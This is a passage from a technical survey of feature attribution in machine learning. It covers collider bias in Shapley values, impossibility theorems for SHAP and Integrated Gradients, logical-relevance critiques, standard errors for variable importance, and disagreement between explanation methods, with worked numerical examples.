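Diabetes is 1 for 15% of patients and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. At a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrates and about 21% if the patient ate 60. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes becomes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as negatively related to diabetes, although the two are independent. This happens because glucose is a *collider*, a variable with two causes, and comparing cases with the same value of a collider creates an association between its causes.

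Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values also gave carbohydrates a misleading negative score. Another variant, do-Shapley, intervenes on every feature and measures the effect on the outcome. Here it gives every feature a score of zero, which is correct if the goal is to change the disease but doesn't help diagnose it.

Their own method, cc-Shapley, observes the feature being scored and intervenes on the others. Intervening on glucose cuts its links to diabetes and breakfast, so it creates no association between the two, and carbohydrates score zero. In the blood-test example, if the baseline and the disease both cause the test result, x2 scores zero and x1 scores 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2. At (1, −1) these scores add up to 1.25, but the prediction is 2, so cc-Shapley does not satisfy completeness.

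Martin and Haufe also tested cc-Shapley on measurements of eight proteins with a known causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Considered alone, the protein PKC had a slightly positive relation to the target protein. Ordinary Shapley values showed the relation as mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley showed it as slightly positive.

All these methods need causal information that the data alone usually do not supply. Users of *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, have to enter a causal order for the features and, for causal Shapley values, state which groups have a hidden common cause. A partial order is enough. This matters because data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features and rarely come with a full causal graph, as Frye and colleagues note. Cc-Shapley needs the whole graph, including the position of the outcome.

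In some cases, an algorithm can recover the causal graph from data. DirectLiNGAM can do this if all relations are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe used it in 3,000 simulated systems. It would not work for the linear example because the features there are jointly normal.

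## What a score allows one to conclude about the model

Scores can mislead people even on questions that concern only the fitted function, not the data or causes. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether entering a higher income would raise the model's estimate, or a developer may ask whether the model ignores a feature.

In a linear model, one can usually answer both questions from the scores. A contribution is the slope times the difference between the feature's value and its reference value, so dividing by that difference gives the slope. In the linear example at (1, −1), the slopes are 3/1 = 3 and −1/(−1) = 1. The division fails only when a feature is at its reference value, because it becomes 0/0.

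In richer models, dividing an Integrated Gradients score by the distance gives the average slope along the line from the reference to the input, which may differ from the slope at the input. In the product example, the scores of 3 and 3 become 3/2 = 1.5 and 3/3 = 1, but the slopes at (2, 3) are 3 and 2. In the formula of Taimeskhanov and Garreau, a score is the slope times the distance plus a remainder that depends on curvature. Dividing by the distance therefore leaves an error of the remainder divided by the distance, and one cannot tell its size from the scores alone.

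If the reference is a whole distribution, dividing the score by the input's distance from the mean may give a number unlike any slope of the model. Suppose a model computes x² + x, and the reference is the distribution of x, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The mean of x is 0 and the average prediction is 1/3. At x = 0.1 the prediction is 0.11, so the score is about −0.22, and dividing by 0.1 gives about −2.2. The true slope there is 1.2, and the slope is never below −1 in this range.

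### Reading the sign and reading zero

Even in a linear model, the sign of a feature's score depends on both the feature's coefficient and whether its value is above or below the reference value. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the prediction, as many readers assume. For example, take the model f = x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a reference value of 0. Raising x always raises the prediction, but the score is negative whenever x is negative, which is half of all cases. Dividing the score by x minus its reference value gives the correct sign in all of these cases.

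For x² + x, the sign is wrong when x lies between −0.5 and about 0.26, which is 38% of cases. Dividing by x corrects some of these but makes the sign wrong for x below −0.5, and the total share of wrong signs is still 38%.

A feature with a score of zero can still affect the model's output, although it is often assumed to do nothing. In a linear model, a feature with a large coefficient scores zero whenever it is at its reference value. In other models, a zero can also come from positive and negative effects that cancel out, as in the earlier example x1·x2 − x1·x3.

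If a method gives unused features a score of zero, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal do, a non-zero score proves that the model's output depends on the feature somewhere. The feature may still have no effect near the explained input. For example, with the function min(x, 1) from the section on references, x gets a score of 1 at x = 2, where small changes to x do not change the output.

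### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The three functions below are small ReLU networks with one feature. The explained input is x = 2 and the reference is x = 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Score of x at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

Completeness makes the score 2 in every row, because x is the only feature and the prediction rises from 0 to 2. But raising x from 2 to 2.5 raises the first prediction, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which of these will happen.

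*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what can be concluded from any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If a model is a sum of curves, one for each feature, these two properties imply that a feature's score equals its curve's value at the input minus the curve's average over the reference, so the score contains no information about the curve's shape near the input.

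The theorem also requires a sufficiently rich class of models. The class must include models that behave in a chosen way near the input and can still be adjusted further away, and the reference must lie at least partly in that more distant region. Two models with equal scores and opposite local behaviour can then be built as follows:

1. Choose two curves for the feature that have the same value at the explained input, one rising and one falling there.
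2. Calculate the average of each curve over the reference.
3. Bend one curve outside the neighbourhood of the input until the two averages are equal.

The feature now has the same score in both models. If the other features also have the same curves in both, the complete list of scores is identical. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the required class of models as only moderately rich, and neural networks easily meet the condition. Linear models do not, because a line that slopes down near the input slopes down everywhere.

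### Why no test based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose the question is whether a small increase in a feature raises the prediction. The analyst sees the scores but not the model, and uses some rule to answer yes or no. The rule may be a simple threshold or something much more complicated, and it may involve chance. Two probabilities describe its quality:

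- Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when yes is correct, for the model in the class where this probability is lowest.
- Specificity is the probability of answering no when no is correct, again for the least favourable model.

An analyst who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

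sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The two models have the same scores, so the rule must output yes with the same probability, q, for both. Yes is correct for the model that rises and no is correct for the model that falls, so sensitivity is at most q and specificity is at most 1 − q.

The same argument applies to other questions about local behaviour, such as whether the model ignores a feature near the input. Computing the scores more precisely would not help, since the theorem assumes they are exact. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of strongly correlated features.

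### Experiments on trained networks

Because a theorem about the worst-case model doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained neural networks. They compared how well SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME find changes to a feature that would move the prediction in the desired direction, and how well they detect features that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour near the input.

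For each method, they varied the score at which the answer switches from no to yes and plotted sensitivity against specificity as an ROC curve. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and a useful score produces a curve above it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often near chance. The theorem does not cover the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, because their scores do not have to add up to a difference between predictions. These three methods did better in some of the comparisons, but in others all five were near chance.

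The size of the change matters especially for the gradient, which is exact for an infinitely small change and becomes less reliable as the change grows. In the third row of the table above, lowering x from 2 to 0 lowers the prediction from 2 to 0, although the slope of −1 at x = 2 suggests that the prediction would rise to 4.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no rule works for every model in a rich class, but a rule may still work for most models that people train. For example, if a network is nearly linear around both the input and the reference, the remainder is small, and dividing the score by the distance gives nearly the right slope. The analyst cannot tell from the scores whether this is the case and has to check it separately.

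Knowledge about the model can also make the inference valid. Suppose an analyst knows that a model is a sum of one-feature curves, and that each curve either never falls or never rises. With a single reference input, dividing a non-zero score by the distance then gives the correct direction for that feature, though not its slope at the input. Some lenders impose such a restriction so that a higher income can never reduce a credit score. The analyst needs this knowledge because a model can rise and then fall, as the third network in the table does.

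The simplest way around the theorem is to query the model directly, which works even for very complicated models. To find out whether raising x from 2 to 2.5 raises the prediction, a user can run the model on both values. The user has to specify which features change, by how much, and what happens to the others. Attribution scores let users skip this step, which Bilodeau and colleagues consider essential.

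Some questions concern a whole neighbourhood, such as the share of nearby inputs for which raising x raises the prediction. An analyst can estimate this share by drawing random inputs from the neighbourhood and counting those for which this holds. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that such repeated evaluations of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods once the user has defined the task. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 18,445 random inputs are enough to put the estimate within one percentage point of the true share with at least 95% probability, however many features the model has. Sampling cannot prove that a feature has no effect at all, because the feature might affect the prediction only in a region so small that the sample misses it.

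### Logical relevance

A separate critique of SHAP comes from researchers in formal logic. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, argue that SHAP scores can rank features that have no bearing on a prediction above the features that determine it. The latest paper in this series, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), includes a very small example:

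| x1 | x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explained input is (1, 1). All four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally likely, so the features are independent, and marginal and conditional removal give the same results. The average prediction is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known.

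If x1 comes first, it raises the value from 0.75 to 1, and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it raises the value from 0.75 to 1.25, and x1 then lowers it to 1. The SHAP score of x1 is the average of 0.25 and −0.25, which is 0. The score of x2 is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25. But when x1 is 1, the prediction is 1 regardless of x2.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) generalizes this example. It replaces the first two predictions with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α is any nonzero number, and the SHAP scores of x1 and x2 become 0 and α. The score of x2 can therefore be made as large as one likes without changing the predictions for x1 = 1. Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous functions with the same problem, so it does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

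These papers define relevance through *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values in the instance being explained guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. For numerical predictions, the analyst can require only that the output stay within a chosen tolerance. In the example, {x1} is the only abductive explanation, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not.

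Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, measured how often an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP score than a relevant one. In a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, this happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs (about 20%). In another published tree, which predicts whether fruit is ripe, it happened for 82 of 486 (about 17%). In five decision diagrams, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested. All these calculations assume that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, which would not be true of real patients or fruit.

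Complete reversals, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one has a non-zero score, are less common. *Explainability is Not a Game* reports that a check of all functions of four yes/no features with a yes/no output found none.

### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues do not blame the Shapley formula. They keep it and replace the value function:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

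This resembles the measure of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, in which a group of voters either can or cannot pass a motion. In the example above, v is 1 for {x1} and {x1, x2} and 0 for the other two sets, so the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

The AND function from an earlier section also shows the difference. At the input (1, 0), x2 = 0 guarantees an output of 0. SHAP gives x1 a score of 0.125 and x2 a score of −0.375, while the corrected scores are 0 and 1.

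Létoffé and colleagues show that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores also work for unordered categories, such as species of flower, because v depends only on whether the prediction stays the same. But the scores no longer divide up the prediction. They sum to 1 for any non-constant model, and they do not indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

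For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long, so nuSHAP, the software for the corrected scores, can instead check whether the guarantee holds within a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0 for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a data set of iris flowers, so their conclusion that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated is too strong for some of their results.

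### Whether the two scores should agree

Relevance and SHAP scores measure different quantities, so a disagreement between them does not by itself show that either is wrong. Relevance depends on which feature values guarantee one fixed output. A SHAP score measures how much a feature changes the expected output, averaged over situations in which the other features may be unknown.

*Explainability is Not a Game* illustrates the difference with a college's model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 0 unless they study arts, in which case it predicts 4 if they come from a non-urban household and 7 if they come from an urban one. The prediction to be explained is for an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences.

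SHAP gives honours status a score of 0, the urban household about 0.08 and the field of study −0.5. Only honours status is relevant, because it guarantees the prediction of 1. But the score for the field of study also has a clear meaning. If all combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is about 1.42 for all students and 0.5 for science students. Learning the field of study therefore changes the expected prediction a lot if honours status is unknown, but not at all if it is known. The SHAP score averages over both cases.

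The score's dependence on other students can still be surprising. If the model predicted 2 and 3 activities for the two groups of arts students instead of 4 and 7, the score for honours status would rise from 0 to about 0.28 and become the largest, even though the predictions for honours students would be the same. This is reasonable if the score is used to compare a student with the average, because the average prediction has changed, but not if it is used to explain what guarantees the prediction of 1.

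Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that the two measures are not comparable. They answer that irrelevant features should have no importance, because changing a prediction by altering as few features as possible never involves altering an irrelevant one. In the college example, changing honours status alone is enough. This is a good reason not to use SHAP scores to find the smallest change that alters a prediction, but it does not show that the scores misstate the average contributions they are defined to measure. Their objection is stronger against the common description of a zero SHAP score as "no contribution", which readers easily take to mean that the feature played no part in the prediction.

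The corrected scores also have weaknesses when features are continuous. In the linear example, x1 and x2 can take any value, so fixing only one of them never guarantees the prediction, even within a tolerance. Only the full set therefore has a value of 1, and each feature scores 1/2. The scores would be the same with coefficients of 300 and 1. Checking the guarantee within a sample can also produce equal scores, because one exact value may single out the explained case, as it may when estimating conditional averages. Either feature alone then appears to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow near matches to count as equal, but this again makes the scores depend on how close a match has to be.

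## Uncertainty and disagreement between methods

The standard error that regression software prints beside each coefficient estimates how much the coefficient would vary between samples of the same size from the same population. The usual formula assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus independent noise of constant variance. In the linear example, with 100 cases and noise of variance 13, the standard error of each coefficient is √(13/(100·0.75)), or about 0.42, where 0.75 is the part of each feature's variance that the other feature does not explain.

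If the feature's mean is known, the standard error of a contribution is the coefficient's standard error times the feature's distance from that mean. At (1, −1), both distances are 1, so the contributions of 3 and −1 each have a standard error of 0.42. Few attribution tools report anything similar. Burk and colleagues compare nine software packages for feature importance and find confidence intervals or tests in only three.

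A score can vary for four reasons:

| Source of variation | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling inside the method | Repeat the calculation on the same model | More draws |
| The training sample | Refit the model on other samples | More data |
| The choice among equally accurate models | Compare the scores of several good models | Outside knowledge about which model is right |
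| The choice of method | Compare methods on the same model | A more precise question |

More computation alone reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. Suppose we estimate the marginal SHAP score of x1 at (1, −1) by drawing m reference cases from the data. A case with x1 = r1 contributes 3·(1 − r1). These contributions have a standard deviation of 3, so the sampling error of their average is 3/√m, which is 0.3 for 100 draws and 0.03 for 10,000. The standard error of 0.42 from the training sample stays the same.

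A regression's standard error covers only the second kind, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model's form is correct. In the Swiss fertility data, adding squared terms for two variables greatly increased their shares of R², a change that the first regression's standard errors could not have predicted.

### Standard errors for global importance

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, treat importance as an unknown property of the population, like a true regression coefficient. They define it as the performance of the best possible model minus that of the best possible model without the feature. With squared error, this is the population version of LOCO. Performance can also mean R², classification accuracy or AUROC. They estimate it as follows:

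1. Divide the data into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and use the others to train two models, one with the feature and one without it.
3. Measure the difference in performance on the part set aside, and repeat this for every part.
4. Average the differences, and calculate a standard error from how much the results vary between cases.

The models can be of any flexibility, provided they approach the best possible model fast enough as the number of cases, n, grows. Performance is flat around its maximum, which is at the best model, so a model error of size δ lowers it only by an amount proportional to δ². If δ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), this loss shrinks faster than the ordinary sampling error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01.

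The standard error is unreliable when the true importance is zero. The best models with and without the feature are then the same function, so their errors don't differ on any case and the variation that the standard error measures disappears. The estimate and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio depends on small errors in the two fitted models, whose distribution is unknown. A test may then produce too many false positives or almost no positives. Linear regression avoids this problem because LOCO is proportional to the squared t-statistic, and the distribution of t is known when the coefficient is zero.

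Williamson and colleagues solve this problem by measuring the performance of the two models on different halves of the data. The two results then vary independently, so their difference has an ordinary standard error even if the feature is useless. However, splitting the data makes the estimate less precise. In the linear example, the LOCO of x2 is 0.75. With 2,000 test cases, normal noise and correct models, its standard error is about 0.14 if both models are tested on all the cases and 0.85 if each is tested on a different half. The test with split data would probably miss x2, but it would still detect x1, whose LOCO is 6.75 with a standard error of about 1.1.

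With enough data, even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also provide a test of whether importance exceeds a threshold the analyst chooses.

### Tests in xplainfi

Burk and colleagues' R package, xplainfi, offers three main approaches:

- For permutation importance, it repeatedly splits the data, trains a new model each time and corrects the standard error for the overlap between training sets. The correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, replaces the variance factor 1/J for J splits with 1/J + (test cases)/(training cases). With 25 splits and 90% of cases used for training, this almost doubles the standard error. More splits reduce only the first term.
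- For LOCO, it compares the errors of the full and reduced models on each test case, using a test by Lei and colleagues.
- For conditional permutation importance, it replaces the feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no further information about the outcome, and tests whether the error rises.

Burk and colleagues demonstrate the package on simulated data in which Y = 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise. The feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own, and x4 is pure noise. The knockoff test correctly finds no significant importance for x2 (p = 0.11) or x4 (p = 0.40), but the LOCO test gives x4 a p-value of about 2·10⁻³³.

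This p-value may be correct for the two random forests in the test. By default, the forest software selects each split from a random subset of the features, whose size is the square root of the number of features, rounded down. The full forest, with four features, therefore has two candidates at each split, while the forest without x4 has only one. This probably makes the second forest slightly less accurate, and such a difference can be detected with a large test set. The p-value therefore does not establish that x4 helps to predict Y in the population.

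### Averaging models or averaging scores

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, doubt that modern models meet the n^(−1/4) condition. According to the theory they cite, the error of a large neural network with 20 features typically shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/22), though hidden structure in the data can make it shrink faster. At 10,000 cases, n^(−1/22) is still 0.66. If the model's error shrinks this slowly, it may matter more than the sampling error that the standard error describes.

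A common remedy is to train several models and average their scores. Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging the models' predictions first and then scoring the combined model. Suppose Y = 3·x1 plus noise, x1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and two models have coefficients of 2 and 4:

| | LOCO | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Model with coefficient 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Model with coefficient 4 | 8 | 24 |
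| Average of the two scores | 8 | 18 |
| Score of the averaged model, with coefficient 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Correct value | 9 | 18 |

Without x1, the expected squared error is 9 above the noise. Each fitted model's error is already 1 above the noise, so its LOCO is 9 − 1 = 8. The subtracted 1 is the square of the error in the coefficient, so it is positive whether the coefficient is too low or too high, and averaging the scores cannot remove it. Permutation importance uses the same model before and after shuffling, so the squared term cancels and leaves 2·3·(fitted coefficient). This is linear in the coefficient, so the two models' errors offset each other when the scores are averaged.

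Paillard and colleagues show that the same distinction holds more generally. The error in LOCO and SAGE depends quadratically on model error, while the error in permutation importance and its conditional version depends on it linearly. Averaging B models multiplies the variance of their predictions by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B, where ρ is the correlation between their outputs. For ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 0.55. Paillard and colleagues state that the error in LOCO shrinks by the same factor, but their proof works only if the models with and without the feature are equally biased, a condition they don't state. Averaging does not reduce bias, so if the biases differ, part of the error remains.

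On three simulated benchmarks with 20 features each, averaging the models' predictions before computing importance gave more accurate LOCO scores and identified relevant features better. For conditional permutation importance, the difference was negligible, as the theory predicts. Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank. Combining ten models gave an R² of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models. Two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat stood out more clearly in the combined model's scores. The true importance of these proteins is unknown, so the improvement in R² is only indirect evidence that the combined model's scores are more accurate.

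### The range across good models

Averaging gives one number, which hides how much good models differ. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose reporting a range instead. They define *model class reliance* as the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. In one illustration, they use 300 simulated cases with two features and find, among low-error classifiers with curved boundaries, the one that relies least on the first feature and the one that relies most on it.

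In the linear example, the range can be calculated exactly across all models a·x1 + b·x2 whose mean squared error is at most 13.75, compared with 13 for the best model (an R² of at least 0.47, compared with 0.50). If reliance is measured by permutation importance, it equals a·(7 − b) for x1 and b·(5 − a) for x2.

| Feature | Best model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 18 | 10.8 | 26.7 |
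| x2 | 2 | 0 | 5.4 |

Every linear model this accurate relies heavily on x1, but at least one, 3.5·x1, ignores x2. A single model's scores could not show this.

The range depends on the tolerance and the type of model. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't shrink to a point as the sample grows. If x1 and x2 were identical, 4·x1 and 4·x2 would both be best models, so the lowest reliance would be zero for each feature even with no tolerance and unlimited data.

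### Linear and tree models that predict the same class

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much SHAP scores differ between models of different types. The study used 24 data sets and five models for each (logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble). It compared the models only on test cases for which all five predicted the same class, about 68% of cases on average. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the features identically and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

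Over 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation between feature attributions was 0.676 for two tree models but only 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. In census data on income, XGBoost, a boosted tree model, typically ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest. Logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest, so the result of a fairness audit could depend on which model the analyst explained.

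Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement, and supports this with a controlled comparison on 20 data sets. When trained on the same data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost does no random sampling at its default settings, so changing the seed probably reproduced the same model. Neural networks fit the conclusion less well, since two networks had an average correlation of 0.552, only slightly higher than the 0.525 between linear and tree models. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theory does not explain this.

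According to the paper's theorem, if the true function contains an interaction, tree models' SHAP scores agree more with one another than with those of linear models, even with unlimited data. In the proof, two tree models approach the same function as the data grow. SHAP scores depend only on the function and the distribution of the features, so the two models' scores become equal. A linear model cannot represent the interaction, so its scores stay different.

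By the argument in the first part, a linear model and a tree model that computed the same function would receive the same scores. The gap therefore arises because the two models compute different functions. Even when they assign the same class, their numerical outputs can differ, and the scores explain those outputs. For example, the AND function from earlier sections with a threshold of 0.5 and the linear function (x1 + x2)/2 with a threshold of 0.75 both assign the positive class only at (1, 1). At (1, 0), the SHAP scores for x1 and x2 are 0.125 and −0.375 for AND but 0.25 and −0.25 for the linear function.

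The gap can remain even if the true function has no interactions, contrary to another claim in the theorem. For example, if the function is x1² and x1 is symmetric around 0, a tree model can follow the curve while a linear model gives x1 a slope of about zero. Some of the measured gap may also come from the software, because the study used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression, and the two can remove features differently. The gap was only 0.078 with LIME, which the study tested on five data sets, compared with 0.261 with SHAP.

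The measurements still show that two models can make the same decision but have different explanations. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between several models for each case. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data sets used to test them, and models can agree because they share a flaw.

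### How often methods disagree

Methods can also disagree about a fixed model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, but most still expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs.

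Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets, which covered criminal risk scores, credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

On the criminal risk data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This matches the difference in what they measure, which is slopes for the first pair and contributions for the second. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions.

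Agreement was lower for text. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in a news sentence. For photographs, agreement depended on the unit each method scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of pixels, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for each method to find "the true explanation". This may account for part of the difference, but slopes and contributions differ even for a linear model, where both are exact.

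In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and industry practitioners (their introduction gives 24). In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants resolved disagreements, and in 86% of responses participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. KernelSHAP was the most popular choice, at 66.7%.

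*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This may spare users conflicting explanations, but it changes the model, so it does not show which explanation of the original model was right.

### Errors and different questions

Some disagreements are errors. If two runs of KernelSHAP on the same model and input rank the features differently, at least one has used too few draws. Other disagreements arise because the methods measure different quantities, as when the gradient and SHAP give x2 opposite signs in the linear example.

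Sarpong and Commey propose a principle for telling the two apart: a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a removal rule, a path and a way of altering inputs. Otherwise it reflects those choices. They recommend checking a disagreement in this order:

1. Make sure that both methods explain the same output, such as a probability or a log odds, and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
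2. Compare their removal rules and references.
3. Estimate each method's sampling error by running it again with more draws.
4. Report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

The checks would resolve many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues measured, since the gradient and Integrated Gradients fail the second check. But the principle is too strict, because a disagreement can be informative when the methods differ in one known way. With a zero reference, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients agree on every linear model, so their disagreement in the product example means that the slopes change between the reference and the input. Occlusion and the single-reference Shapley value also disagree in that example. They use the same removal rule and differ only in how they divide joint effects, so their disagreement means that the features interact.
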